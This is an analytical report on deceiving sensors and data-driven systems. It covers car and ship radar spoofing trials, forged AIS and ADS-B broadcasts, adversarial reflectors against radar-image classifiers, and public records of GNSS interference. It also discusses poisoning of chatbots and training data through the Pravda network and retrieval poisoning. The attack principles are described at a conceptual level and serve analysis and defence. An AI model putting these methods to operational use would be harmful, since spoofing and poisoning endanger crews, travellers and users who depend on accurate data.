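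A radar measures the time t between sending a signal and receiving its echo. The signal travels to the object and back in that time, so the distance is half the delay times the speed of light:

d = c·t/2.

A radar echo that returns after 10 microseconds comes from an object about 1,500 metres away. If an attacker adds a delay of one microsecond, the object appears 150 metres farther away.

The radar gets the object's speed from a change in frequency, the Doppler effect. An approaching object returns the waves slightly closer together, which raises their frequency by

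Δf = 2·f·v/c,

where f is the transmitted frequency and v is the speed towards the radar. For a car radar working at 77 gigahertz and an object approaching at 30 metres per second, the rise is 15,400 hertz, or one part in five million.

When an object approaches a radar, its distance shrinks from one measurement to the next, and its echo returns at a higher frequency than the radar transmitted. A crude false echo may change only the distance, and a residual check that compares the change in distance with the shift in frequency will catch it, but a careful attacker changes both together.

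### Returning an altered copy

The basic technique is to record the radar's pulse and send back an altered copy. Delaying the copy makes the false object appear farther away, shifting its frequency gives the object a false speed, and sending several copies creates several objects. The attacker doesn't need to know in advance what the pulse will look like.

An attacker can't send a copy of a radar pulse until the pulse arrives, so the false object normally appears farther away than the attacker's transmitter. To make it appear closer, the attacker has to predict the next pulse. The copy also reaches the radar from the direction of the transmitter, which limits where the false object can appear.

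The same technique can draw a tracking radar off its target. Such a radar follows one object by ignoring echoes that arrive outside a narrow window of expected delays. To escape, an aircraft first sends back a stronger copy that coincides with its real echo, and the radar starts to follow the copy. The aircraft then delays the copy a little more each time, and the window moves with it until the real echo falls outside. When the aircraft stops transmitting, the window is empty and the radar has to search again. The Texas group gradually took over satellite navigation receivers in much the same way.

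### Car radars in the laboratory and on the road

Most of the detailed public trials used car radars, which researchers can buy or imitate. These radars transmit sweeps of steadily rising frequency. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing frequency has risen, and the radar calculates distance from the difference between the two. An attacker who sends back a copy of the signal at a slightly higher frequency reduces that difference, so the false object can appear closer than the attacker's transmitter.

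Early work took place indoors. Komissarov and Wool (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, falsified distance and speed together, so that the false object moved as a real vehicle could. According to a later paper, they connected the attacking and attacked devices with 15-metre cables, so they did not have to match the radar's timing over the air, the hardest part of the task. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) reported wireless attacks on automotive-grade radars at 76 to 78 gigahertz, the band today's cars use. The researchers created several moving false objects in different directions and used noise to remove real ones.

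*mmSpoof*, by Vennam, Jain and colleagues, describes a device that catches a radar's signal, shifts its frequency and returns it, so the device's clock doesn't need to match the radar's. They tested it outdoors on a commercial 24-gigahertz radar. In one trial, a car 35 metres away appeared at 25, 15 and then 5 metres. They strengthened the signal at each step because a radar might reject a nearby object with a faint echo.

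For the road trial, the researchers mounted the radar on a moving car, placed the device on a tripod, and tried to add 30 metres to the measured distance and 2 metres per second to the speed. Compared with laser scanner measurements, the median error was 1.8 per cent for distance and 2.7 per cent for speed, across more than 400 readings. The largest distance error was about 7 per cent. Vennam and colleagues report these results as "success rates" of 98 and 97 per cent, but the figures measure how closely the false reading matched the intended one, not how many attempts worked.

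*MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that adds, hides and moves objects in what a car radar detects. The radar registers an object only if its echo stands out from the average signal level around it. To hide an object, the attacker raises that level until the real echo no longer stands out. To move one, the attacker hides it and adds a false one elsewhere. The attacker does not know the radar's settings beforehand and works them out by listening to its signal. The attacker's timing must be very precise, since an error of 20 billionths of a second shifts the false object by 3 metres.

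The study's best accuracy figures come from simulation. With realistic car radar settings, 90 per cent of the false objects were within 1.09 metres and 0.12 metres per second of the distance and speed the attacker intended. The physical prototype was much less accurate, with mean errors of 7.53 metres and 1.42 metres per second in 100 trials. The researchers' equipment could not reach car radar frequencies, so they built both the attacking device and the radar to work at 1.5 gigahertz, where their radar could only separate objects at least 6 metres apart. A simulation of this equipment predicted slightly larger distance errors than the researchers measured, which makes the simulation of real car radars more believable, but the simulation of the prototype underestimated the speed errors.

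The road tests used real cars but the same 1.5-gigahertz prototype radar, although Duke University's *Engineers Develop Hack to Make Automotive Radar Hallucinate* describes "real-world radar systems in actual cars". In one test, a car driving away from a stationary radar vanished from the readings at about 50 metres after the attack started. In another, the attacker's car pulled away from the car carrying the radar, but the radar showed it approaching. Hunt and colleagues present these tests as case studies and give no success rate for hiding or moving objects on the road.

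In both road trials, the researchers recorded what the radar measured. They did not connect the radar to a car's brakes or let the car check the readings against a camera, so the trials can't show how often such an attack would cause an accident.

### False data on a ship's radar display

A ship's radar display is a decision-support system. It tracks other vessels, calculates how close each will come and marks the dangerous ones. The officer on watch then decides whether to turn. On many ships the antenna sends its picture to the display over the same network that carries position, speed and compass readings. *Attacking (and defending) the Maritime Radar System* (Longo, Russo and colleagues, 2022) points out that the standard formats for this data include no check on who sent a message. Malicious software on the network can therefore change the picture even when the antenna is working normally.

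The researchers connected a widely used commercial display to a simulated ship and radar antenna. In one attack, the software added a false ship approaching from the right. Collision rules normally require a ship to give way to a vessel crossing from that side, so a crew would have reason to turn, perhaps towards real traffic. The display tracked the false ship and marked it as dangerous. In another attack, the software erased a slower ship ahead and redrew it on a course out of the way. The real ships were dangerously close, but the display no longer showed a reason to turn. A cruder attack covered most of the screen with false echoes.

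Longo and colleagues ran 25 versions of each scenario with varying traffic. The false data made up about 1 per cent or less of the radar traffic. No crew took part, so the experiment does not show whether officers would have looked out of the window or noticed a contradiction. Getting the attack software aboard is a serious obstacle because ships' navigation networks are usually offline. The researchers expect an attacker to plant it during maintenance and program it to choose when to attack.

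The researchers also built a detector that learns how the antenna's messages normally look. It flagged at least 99 per cent of the false messages in every scenario, and about 0.1 per cent of the genuine ones. Genuine messages were far more common, so in the test with the invented ship it flagged 900 genuine messages and 1,256 false ones. It would probably miss false echoes received by the antenna, because the antenna would pass them on in its usual format.

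### Position broadcasts without a signature

Ships and aircraft also broadcast their own positions. Aircraft use ADS-B, which transmits their identity, position, altitude and speed. Ships use AIS, the Automatic Identification System, which international rules have required since 2002 on ships above 300 gross tonnage on international voyages. Both systems normally take the position from satellite navigation, so a ship with a spoofed receiver will unintentionally broadcast a false position.

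An attacker can also forge the message itself, either describing a vessel that doesn't exist or giving a false position for a real one. Neither system authenticates its messages, which carry no digital signature to prove who sent them. A receiver can check that a message is complete and in the right format, but a forged message can pass both checks. According to Longo and colleagues, the few rules on AIS security protect its radio band from unauthorised transmitters but don't help a receiver recognise false content. Adding signatures would be difficult because all ships need to understand one another's messages, including those from old equipment.

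The radar display experiment included a controlled demonstration of forged AIS messages. For the invented vessel, the software wrote messages with a position, course and speed that matched the false radar echo, and the ship's other navigation equipment showed the vessel as real. For the redrawn vessel, genuine AIS messages kept arriving, so the software had to send its own more often to override the genuine ones. The demonstration shows that standard equipment accepts well-formed forged messages. It does not show from how far away an attacker could transmit them by radio, because the software put them directly on the ship's network.

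Comparing AIS with radar is the obvious way to detect a fake ship, and it should work against an attacker who can only forge broadcasts. In this experiment the attacker controlled both sources, so agreement between them did not show that a ship was real. Air traffic control has a similar weakness. Longo and colleagues cite an analysis of the format that control centres use to exchange aircraft tracks. It found that an attacker with access to the connection could add, delete or move aircraft in the data.

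Forgery also makes genuine broadcasts less useful, because an air-defence officer who knows that a military aircraft could broadcast an airliner's identity has reason to doubt a real airliner's message.

### Reflectors that mislead image classifiers

An attacker who cannot plant a backdoor in a radar-image classifier can try to change how the target looks to the radar. The usual tool is a corner reflector, three metal plates at right angles that send radar waves straight back and appear as a bright point in the image. Armies have long used them as decoys. The newer idea is to calculate where to place a reflector and what surface to give it so that a trained classifier mistakes one vehicle for another.

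Many studies alter the finished image instead of using a reflector. Cui, Duan and colleagues (2024) explain in *SAR-AE-SFP* why this may be impossible to reproduce in the field. Each pixel of a synthetic aperture radar image combines many echoes, including their phase (the position of each wave in its cycle), so often no change to the vehicle would alter only the chosen pixels. An attack calculated for one image may also fail when the radar passes at a different angle.

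*A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition*, a Chinese review by Ruan, Cui and colleagues (2024), gives the widest range of results. The attack tried to make a classifier mistake a T-72 tank for a BMP-2, an infantry fighting vehicle. Adding a corner reflector succeeded 12.2 per cent of the time. Changing how strongly the reflector mirrors radar waves raised the success rate to 15.6 per cent, changing how strongly it scatters them in all directions raised it to 72.2 per cent, and changing its surface roughness raised it to 85.6 per cent.

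These figures almost certainly come from simulation. Cui, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Oriented Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Target Recognition*, report a simulation in which reflectors cut a classifier's accuracy from 100 to 14.4 per cent. That drop matches the review's 85.6 per cent exactly, and two researchers worked on both papers. The review's other three figures belong to the same set of results, so they are probably simulated too.

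The same review reports that another attack, SAR-SPA, had average success rates of 15 to 83 per cent across ten neural networks. Random changes caused errors in only 1 to 5 per cent of cases, so the calculated design mattered. Nearly all the rates for individual vehicles correspond to a whole number of images out of 360, which would fit a test set with one image for each degree of viewing angle. Such a set is easy to produce in a simulator but unusual in a measured collection.

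In *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022) took real radar images from the MSTAR collection and calculated the echoes that extra reflectors would add. Adding one reflector fooled eight networks 53.7 per cent of the time on average. In one case, a network classified a rocket launcher as a tank with 97 per cent confidence. But the reflectors were only simulated, and the method could place them in a vehicle's radar shadow, where the beam does not reach the ground.

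Two studies from 2026 are limited by a lack of physical tests. *Amplitude Modulation-Guided Adversarial Example Generation Method for SAR Imagery* changes only bright points on the target and tests these changes with simulated echoes. *SRAW-Attack* slightly warps the whole image, and its researchers say that doing this physically "remains challenging". The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Source | What the attacker changed | Basis of the result | Success rate |
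|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | Reflector added | Probably simulated | 12.2 |
| Ruan and colleagues | Reflector's mirror-like reflection | Probably simulated | 15.6 |
| Ruan and colleagues | Reflector's scattering | Probably simulated | 72.2 |
| Ruan and colleagues | Reflector's surface roughness | Almost certainly simulated | 85.6 |
| Peng and colleagues | One, two or three reflectors added | Real images, calculated reflectors | 53.7, 77.1, 87.2 |
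| *Amplitude Modulation-Guided Adversarial Example Generation Method for SAR Imagery* | Brightness of points on the target | Altered images, simulated echoes | 35.8 |
| *SRAW-Attack* | Shape of the whole image | Real images, altered digitally | 78.6 |

None of these figures comes from a real vehicle with a real reflector. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) describe the field as having moved from digital images to the "(simulated) physical domain". The simulations give the attacker advantages that a real army might not have. The software can try any surface property, but a real material may not have the required roughness and reflectivity at the radar's wavelength. Peng and colleagues calculated their reflectors using the internal workings of the networks they attacked, which an enemy would normally keep secret.

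Anyone with a radar aircraft could easily run a field test by taking radar images of a parked tank from many angles, with and without the reflectors, and running the classifier on both sets. Until someone publishes such a test, the high success rates show that classifiers are sensitive to a few bright points, not that soldiers could disguise a tank this way.

### What carries over to military radar

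The car trials show that researchers with purchased equipment can make a false object's distance and speed agree, so such agreement is weak evidence that an object is real. The physics is the same for every radar, and an enemy with a military budget could presumably do at least as well.

Signal strength also favours the attacker, because the radar's signal weakens on the way to the object and again on the way back, while the attacker's signal travels only one way. In the *MadRadar* simulation, an attacker 75 metres away matched the strength of the real echo from a vehicle at about 25 metres. The attack was far more effective against vehicles beyond that distance. Military radars work at ranges of many kilometres, where even a fairly weak transmitter can produce a stronger signal than the echo from an aircraft.

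The success rates against car radars do not carry over to military radars, because car radars are cheap and repeat a predictable signal. A military radar can vary its pulses, and its operators can compare its returns with those of other radars. Hunt and colleagues tested a mild form of signal variation by slightly randomising when their radar started each round of measurements. The false objects then appeared in the wrong places, but the attacker could still hide real ones by spreading interference over a much wider area. Operators have a better chance of noticing this because it is closer to jamming. Random timing should help less against a device like mmSpoof, which returns the radar's own signal.

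Adding a second radar at another site makes deception harder, because the delay that puts a false aircraft in the right place for one radar will usually put it somewhere else for the other, unless the attacker answers each separately. Synthetic aperture radar has a similar built-in protection. To plant a convincing truck in the image, a transmitter has to adjust its false echoes throughout the pass as the distance to the radar changes. Slight errors in this adjustment smear the false truck or put it in the wrong place.

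Militaries keep secret which of these protections a given radar has, how well they work, and what devices they build to defeat such protections. The US Navy and Air Force research offices helped pay for *MadRadar*, which suggests military interest but is not evidence that their own radars share the weakness.

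## Records of spoofing and poisoning outside the laboratory

Aircraft and ships constantly broadcast their positions, which gives analysts a public record of where satellite navigation goes wrong. Most interference statistics come from these broadcasts. Others come from pilots' reports, ground receivers and satellites, and each source measures something different.

### How aircraft reveal interference

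Besides a position, each ADS-B report from an aircraft contains a quality score from 0 to 11. According to EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, 11 means that the aircraft is within 7.5 metres of the reported position, and 0 means that the uncertainty exceeds 20 nautical miles. EASA draws the line between good and bad at 7. It looks for several aircraft with bad scores in the same area and counts only those that had a good signal earlier in the flight, which helps rule out broken equipment. For each block of airspace, it then calculates

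share affected = aircraft with a bad score ÷ all aircraft that day

and averages the result over 7 and 30 days.

A bad score suggests jamming, because it means the receiver can no longer determine its position reliably. A spoofed receiver may still report a good score, since the false signals can be consistent with one another. EASA therefore looks for spoofing by checking for impossible speeds. If two reports ten seconds apart put an airliner in places 100 kilometres apart, the implied speed is 36,000 kilometres an hour. This test catches crude takeovers but would miss a drift of half a metre per second like the one in the yacht trial, so the public record of spoofing probably leaves out the subtlest attacks.

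The table gives EASA's worldwide ranking of affected airspaces on 25 November 2026, with 1 the worst.

| Region | Airspace | Last 7 days | Last 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Sea | Ankara | 1 | 1 |
| Black Sea | Sofia | 7 | 4 |
| Black Sea | Bucharest | 6 | 5 |
| Black Sea | Istanbul | 9 | 7 |
| Baltic | Warsaw | 13 | 9 |
| Baltic | Tallinn | 18 | 13 |
| Baltic | Helsinki | 17 | 17 |
| Baltic | Vilnius | 26 | 19 |
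| Eastern Mediterranean | Damascus | 22 | 24 |
| Eastern Mediterranean | Beirut | 42 | 45 |
| Eastern Mediterranean | Nicosia | 41 | 46 |
| Gulf | Emirates | 2 | not listed |
| Gulf | Baghdad | 16 | 10 |
| Gulf | Tehran | 21 | 20 |

Ankara's airspace also borders Syria and Iraq, so its first place may not be due to the Black Sea alone. EASA does not explain why the Emirates came second over seven days but do not appear in the 30-day list. The ranking also requires a representative number of flights, so it provides little information about airspace that airlines avoid.

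### Aviation figures and what they count

The longest consistent series comes from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body. Its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives the number of times aircraft lost the GPS signal per 1,000 flights. The rate was 28.1 in 2021, 30.9 in 2022, 39.9 in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and 57.1 in 2025, although the last figure is provisional and may rise. Aircraft record these losses automatically, so the series does not depend on pilot reports. One flight can lose the signal more than once, so the series does not show what share of flights were affected. It also misses spoofing that never interrupts the signal, which IATA is still developing a way to measure.

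In its annual safety review, IATA (2026) found that airlines' reports of jamming rose by 67 per cent between 2023 and 2025, and their reports of spoofing by 193 per cent. The rate of recorded signal losses rose by 43 per cent over the same period. Spoofing may have spread faster than jamming, but pilots have also had two years to learn to recognise it, and IATA's percentages are not enough to separate the two effects.

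Future reports will be even harder to interpret. EASA guidance now lets airlines stop reporting jamming that had no effect on safety, because the reports had become a burden and added little to the ADS-B data. EASA still wants airlines to report every case of spoofing. Reported jamming could therefore fall just because airlines have followed the guidance.

Spoofing is probably heavily under-reported. In Aviation Week's *Spoofing*, a manager at Honeywell, which makes navigation equipment, says that EASA reported 6,000 spoofing events for 2024 and that the true number is believed to be 50 times higher, or 300,000. The manager gives no basis for the multiplier. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, recorded 36,253 interference events in the 21 months to September 2024, while a separate working group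 estimated 41,000 spoofed flights in a single month. Both figures could be accurate, because one counts events and the other counts flights, and a single transmitter can affect hundreds of flights in a day.

### The Baltic and the 36 transmitters

ICAO records that its council considered a paper with figures on GNSS interference from Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Sweden in June 2025. According to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*, interference affected nearly 123,000 flights in the Baltic region between January and April 2025, or about 1,000 a day. In April it affected more than 27 per cent of flights, and in some areas more than 40 per cent. The countries traced the signals to Kaliningrad, St Petersburg, Smolensk and Rostov. "Disrupted" is a strong word, because the count includes every flight that experienced interference, whether or not the crew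 had to change anything.

In May 2026 Darius Kuliesius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, said that Russia had 36 spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad, up from three in early 2025, and that they could falsify GPS signals up to 450 kilometres away. Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026) notes that he did not explain how the range was measured. Moscow has often denied such accusations. Many later articles repeat the antenna count, including Livingstone's *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (2026), which covers Ukrainian drones that spoofing has sent into allied territory. Livingstone credits Reuters, so the article does not independently confirm the count.

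The range is at least physically plausible for aircraft. The Earth's curvature limits the range between a transmitter near the ground and an airliner flying at 12 kilometres to about 450 kilometres. A car or small boat at that distance would be far below the horizon. The Lithuanian figure therefore probably describes the risk to high-flying aircraft, and people on the ground in most of the area on the regulator's map may notice nothing. People closer to the border do notice the interference. Kuliesius said that online bus timetables in Klaipėda, 50 kilometres from the border, stop working when interference peaks, which tends to happen during Ukrainian drone attacks on Russia.

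Single episodes are harder to attribute. Two waves of interference crossed northern Europe in November 2026, and a Finnair flight had to climb again during its approach to Kuopio before landing on time. Katola (2026), in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*, reports that a Danish naval officer mostly blamed Russia for the wave over Stockholm, while an analyst suspected a ship in the Baltic with its tracker switched off. Aircraft data can't easily settle who was responsible, because they show where receivers failed, not where the transmitter was.

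### Receivers on the ground and in orbit

A monitoring station on the ground can examine the signal itself. The exact position of its antenna is known, so if the position calculated from the satellite signals is different, the signals are false. If the station receives only noise, the cause is jamming. But because of the Earth's curvature, the station may miss a signal that reaches every airliner overhead.

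Barodzka (2026), in *ADS-B Data Analysis for GNSS Interference Mapping*, warns that people misread the popular maps made from aircraft data as showing conditions on the ground. Barodzka runs GPSPATRON, a Polish company that does ground-based interference monitoring, and so has a commercial interest in this claim, but the geometry supports it. From June to November 2024, GPSPATRON and Gdynia Maritime University ran a receiver on the Baltic coast and compared its records with aircraft data for their *Report on GNSS Interference in the Baltic Sea* (2025). All the interference the receiver recorded was jamming.

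The company then put a receiver on a ship. GPSPATRON's *Shipborne Observations near the Kaliningrad Border* reports that every major episode combined false GPS signals with jamming of the Russian, European and Chinese satellite systems. Jamming the other systems helps a spoofer because a receiver that uses all four could otherwise detect the false GPS signals by comparison. In the worst period, from late June through July, the receiver was free of interference only 83.2 per cent of the time. The two studies differ in place and date, so they can't show whether the attackers changed their methods or the ship came within range of signals that the coastal receiver could not pick up.

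Poland's National Institute of Telecommunications found significant disruption to satellite navigation at its own station in Gdańsk on 63 per cent of days in the first half of August 2026. *Polish Institute Reports Continued GNSS Disruption Along Country's North Coast* (Parsonson, 2026) also reports that the institute found a "drastic increase" in deliberate interference since the start of the year. The institute links the interference to electronic warfare systems in the Baltic region, according to *Phones, drones and ships running blind as GPS malfunctions across Poland* (Galka Reczko, 2026). These figures cover one city, but *Satellite navigation not working properly?* (gov.pl, 2025) announced a public map of real-time readings from a network of stations for the rest of the country.

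Ground stations are also useful because victims tend not to report interference. Inside GNSS's *Kaliningrad Jamming and Spoofing Up Close* describes container ports that had to stop their equipment and offshore wind projects that halted work when position data became unreliable. Many of these companies had reasons not to publicise the disruption.

Satellites can cover seas and closed airspace where few aircraft fly. Because a satellite in low orbit moves quickly, the frequency it receives from a transmitter on the ground falls as it passes, and analysts can locate the transmitter from the way the frequency falls. Todd Humphreys's group at Texas used a receiver on the International Space Station to trace strong interference in the eastern Mediterranean to an air base in Syria this way. Newer satellites may add to such records. *Long-Theorized GPS Weakness Exploited On Large Scale* (Cockfield,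 2026) describes one from the company Xona that transmits its own, stronger navigation signal and also receives GPS to check whether the two agree. But a satellite passes over any place only briefly and may miss a transmitter that is off at the time.

### Ships at airports

The largest recent disturbance at sea occurred during the 2026 war between the United States, Israel and Iran. Windward, a ship-tracking company, counted more than 1,100 vessels in the Gulf with false positions in 24 hours. Their AIS broadcasts placed them at airports, on Iranian land and at a nuclear power plant. Windward calls this jamming, although specific false positions are a sign of spoofing. Shipping reports often use the two words interchangeably, so their separate totals for each are unreliable.

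During the fighting in June 2025, Windward put the number at 970 ships a day, leaving out ships affected only briefly or over short distances. It is unclear whether the 2026 figure also leaves them out, so the two numbers aren't enough to conclude that the problem grew. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* cites Wired's similar total of about 1,100 as a parallel assessment, though that total may come from the same data.

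In March 2026 the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which issues security advice to merchant ships in the region, reported more than 600 disruption events in 24 hours, according to gCaptain. By 7 May, JMIC described the interference as sporadic and localised, and said ship tracking in the Gulf had been more reliable since 15 March. The JMIC (2026) update of 4 August still reported recurring interference in the Gulf.

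According to Lloyd's List, both sides used jamming and spoofing, partly to protect themselves from drones, so the ships were not necessarily the targets. It quotes an expert who thought that Iran wanted to close the strait and that neighbouring countries had switched on their drone defences. The vessel types most often affected were bulk carriers (117) and product tankers (100).

### False tracks and how analysts spot them

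On 10 March 2026, the tracking service MarineTraffic noticed ships off Ras Al Khaimah, in the Emirates, that appeared to be sailing in long straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. Schuler (2026), in *Electronic Fog of War*, reports that the ships were not following those tracks. Elsewhere in the region, spoofing made ships appear to move in circles, even when they were stationary. An experienced crew can look out of the window and ignore its own false position. However, Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) notes that each ship rebroadcasts its false position, which then also appears on the charts of ships whose own receivers may be working.

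These tracks were easy to recognise as false because they showed ships passing through airports and a whole fleet forming a straight line at once. When many vessels in one area shift together, a spoofed signal probably reached all of them. If only one vessel appears in the wrong place, someone may have forged its messages.

The best-known forged tracks are of warships. In June 2021, AIS data showed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and the Dutch frigate *Evertsen* leaving Odesa at night and approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Live webcams in Odesa showed both ships still at the quay. Bjorn Bergman, an analyst who worked with the environmental groups SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, then searched for similar tracks and found false positions for nearly 100 naval vessels, using satellite images to check whether the ships were there. Nobody has established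 who forged the tracks. The webcams could expose the Odesa forgery because an AIS forger had no control over them. Open water has no webcams, and a satellite may not pass over for hours, so a commander who had to react within minutes to a destroyer off Sevastopol would have needed radar to check its position.

Interference also makes the record less complete by leading crews to stop broadcasting. On 26 July 2026, JMIC (2026) noted that many ships were crossing the Strait of Hormuz with AIS off, which complicated situational awareness. Fear of attack was probably as much a reason as interference. An area that looks empty on the map may therefore be full of ships, and a fall in the number of false tracks may only mean that fewer ships are transmitting.

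### The Pravda network

The most discussed case of possible poisoning outside the laboratory is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers, which led some researchers to conclude that they are meant for the software that collects text for search engines and language models. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for the Israeli institute INSS, treats the network as a real case of poisoning by a state. The network's material has also entered several language editions of Wikipedia, and Hershkovitz argues that it may later pass from there into training data or search results.

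NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in early 2025. It chose 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread and asked each chatbot about each claim in three ways. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of the 450 replies, and some cited Pravda sites as sources. One of the three prompts for each claim imitated a user who wanted to produce propaganda, so the rate does not apply to ordinary questions.

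Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), writing in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found much lower rates in four chatbots. Five per cent of the replies repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed. These references appeared mainly in answers about obscure subjects on which reputable outlets had published little. The team concluded that the cause was a shortage of good sources, or "data void", rather than successful manipulation of the models.

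The two explanations are compatible. The shortage explains why a search returns a Pravda page but not why someone wrote it, and an operator who wanted to influence chatbots would benefit from picking subjects that nobody else covers. PoisonedRAG likewise worked best when planted texts filled most of the search results. The two camps disagree about intent, and the chatbots' answers are poor evidence of it because a site that publishes propaganda for people can produce the same false reply as one that publishes it for language models.

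Neither test shows that the network altered what a model learned in training. A chatbot that cites a Pravda page has usually found it by searching the web, which would be retrieval poisoning if the network intended it. Asking the same questions with search switched off would help show whether a claim came from web search or training, although a model could also have learned the claim from other Russian media. The chatbots in both studies are now well over a year old, and current models may have different error rates.

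### Poisoning of military systems

Hershkovitz calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and presents four cases as prominent real-world examples. They are the Pravda network; Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse in 2016; the manipulation of Wikipedia and the LAION image collection in 2023; and the warfarin study. None involves a military system. The warfarin study was a laboratory experiment, and in the 2023 work researchers demonstrated what an attacker could do. Only Tay and the Pravda network involved outsiders acting for their own purposes, and Tay's users acted openly.

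The study also lists targeting and intelligence systems among those that poisoning could affect, but it bases this on how the systems work, not on a recorded attack. The four representative cases are also not a complete count of attacks. An army that found poisoned data in a targeting tool would have good reason not to announce it, since the enemy would learn that the attack had worked and how the army had found it.

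### Why the two records cannot be compared

Spoofing leaves public traces because the signal also reaches bystanders, who have no reason to keep it secret. A poisoner, by contrast, only has to place a file where a developer will collect it. Hershkovitz points out that the user may never see the manipulation, that poisoned examples can look valid, and that audits of finished models are expensive and can miss small distortions. A model with a backdoor may also go out of service before the trigger appears.

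The number of cases on record is roughly the number of attacks multiplied by the chance of noticing one. If observers notice half of all spoofed flights, 1,000 recorded cases imply about 2,000 in total. For poisoning, nobody knows the chance of detection. If it is one in a thousand, a hundred attacks would probably leave no record.

Spoofing and poisoning records also count different things. One transmitter near an airport can add hundreds of flights to the statistics in a day, while a poisoned data set that ended up in ten products might count as a single case. Aviation bodies can also calculate the share of all flights affected. Calculating a similar rate for poisoning would require inspecting a known number of models and data sets with a method that reliably detects poisoning.

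## Experiments on whether people notice false data

Armies and airlines rely on operators to catch false data, but records of spoofed signals rarely include what the operator did next. Researchers can test whether people notice false data by giving volunteers wrong information and watching how they react. Endsley's three levels of situational awareness distinguish the ways people can fail. They may not perceive that anything is wrong, may see a problem but misunderstand it, or may misjudge what the system will do next.

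### Noticing a problem

A spoofed drone reports a false position, but its camera still films the ground below it, so an operator can compare the picture with the map. Elfar, Zhu and colleagues tested this at Duke University with 36 participants (*Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, 2019). Each participant supervised several simulated drones in one busy mission and one quiet one. At random moments the software asked them to check whether a drone was at its reported position.

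The participants made 641 checks and got about 17 per cent of them wrong. They most often compared road patterns, with an error rate of 15.0 per cent. The rate was 19.3 per cent when they looked for landmarks and 20.4 per cent when they looked at terrain. The choice of method may not matter much. *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019), from the same group, reports no significant difference in correct detection between strategies.

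Participants did well to get 83 per cent of the checks right, but the software prompted them to look. Without a prompt, an operator has to become suspicious before checking. The check also depends on the true and false positions looking different, so it should work less well over open desert or when the attacker has moved the drone only a short distance.

Airline pilots had no such prompt in *Safety vs. Security* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2019), which tested 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 in a simulator, with the experimenter as a limited co-pilot. In one test, the researchers falsified the glide path, a radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway at the right angle. They moved it about two kilometres along the runway, so an aircraft following it was 107 metres too high.

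Twenty-six of the 30 pilots abandoned the landing, on average 930 feet (about 280 metres) above the ground and little more than a minute before touchdown. The other four could see the runway well and landed. With only 30 pilots in the study, the true rate of abandoned landings among such pilots could be anywhere from about 70 to 96 per cent. The pilots knew that the study was about cyberattacks, though not which attacks or when, and several said that bad weather would have made this one harder to handle. Smith and colleagues cite another simulator study in which crews faced six kinds of attack on navigation and flight management systems and noticed most of the attacks, but not all.

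Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, measured how long pilots take to detect spoofing. Thirty student pilots flew a simulated Cessna 172 on three short flights. In the first, false distances and headings led towards the wrong airport. In the second, flown in poor visibility, they led towards the wrong one of two parallel runways, and the displayed speed was too high. In the third, the displayed speed dropped to zero after take-off.

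The students took 46.7 seconds on average to respond, long enough for an aircraft at 100 knots to cover 2.4 kilometres. Beginners took 52 seconds and the most advanced group 42. Durieux and colleagues call this difference highly significant, but the threshold they give for the test fits a comparison of two groups with six observations in all. Their study had three groups with 30 pilots, so the benefit of experience is less certain than they suggest.

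The students spent 71 per cent of their looking time on the main flight display and related figures, where the false data appeared. The researchers could not falsify the moving map beside the display, so it still showed the true position. Students who looked more at the main display took slightly longer to notice a problem. In a real attack the map would probably be wrong too, since it normally uses the same satellite signals.

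Ship's officers can miss a false reading for much longer. Researchers put 28 qualified officers and final-stage cadets on a simulated bridge, one at a time, and gave them paperwork to do. The gyrocompass then began to drift, so the ship turned while its displayed heading stayed the same. The drift was a fault, not an attack, but it had the same effect as the false drift in the yacht trial, where the crew had agreed to steer by the chart. Only 12 of the 28 reacted, five of them after an alarm sounded. The fastest took more than three and a half minutes. All but one of those who completed more than half the paperwork missed the fault.

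Warning crews beforehand seems to help. *Utilising EEG and eye-tracking in maritime GNSS spoofing incidents* (2026) reports an experiment in which 61 certificated seafarers navigated a simulated ship through the Istanbul Strait during a spoofing attack. Some had received a briefing on cyberattacks and the rest a routine one. Those briefed on cyberattacks relied less on the main electronic display, cross-checked more, completed more safe passages and reported more suspicion. Measuring the drawbacks of that suspicion would require observing warned crews on a voyage without an attack, when the readings they doubt are correct.

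### Working out the cause

All 30 student pilots seemed at first to think that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. Durieux and colleagues attribute this to a general lack of awareness of spoofing. The scenarios may also partly explain this, because two of the three falsified the airspeed. A real aircraft measures airspeed from air pressure, so false satellite signals would not normally change it, and a pilot who sees it fall to zero has good reason to suspect a broken instrument.

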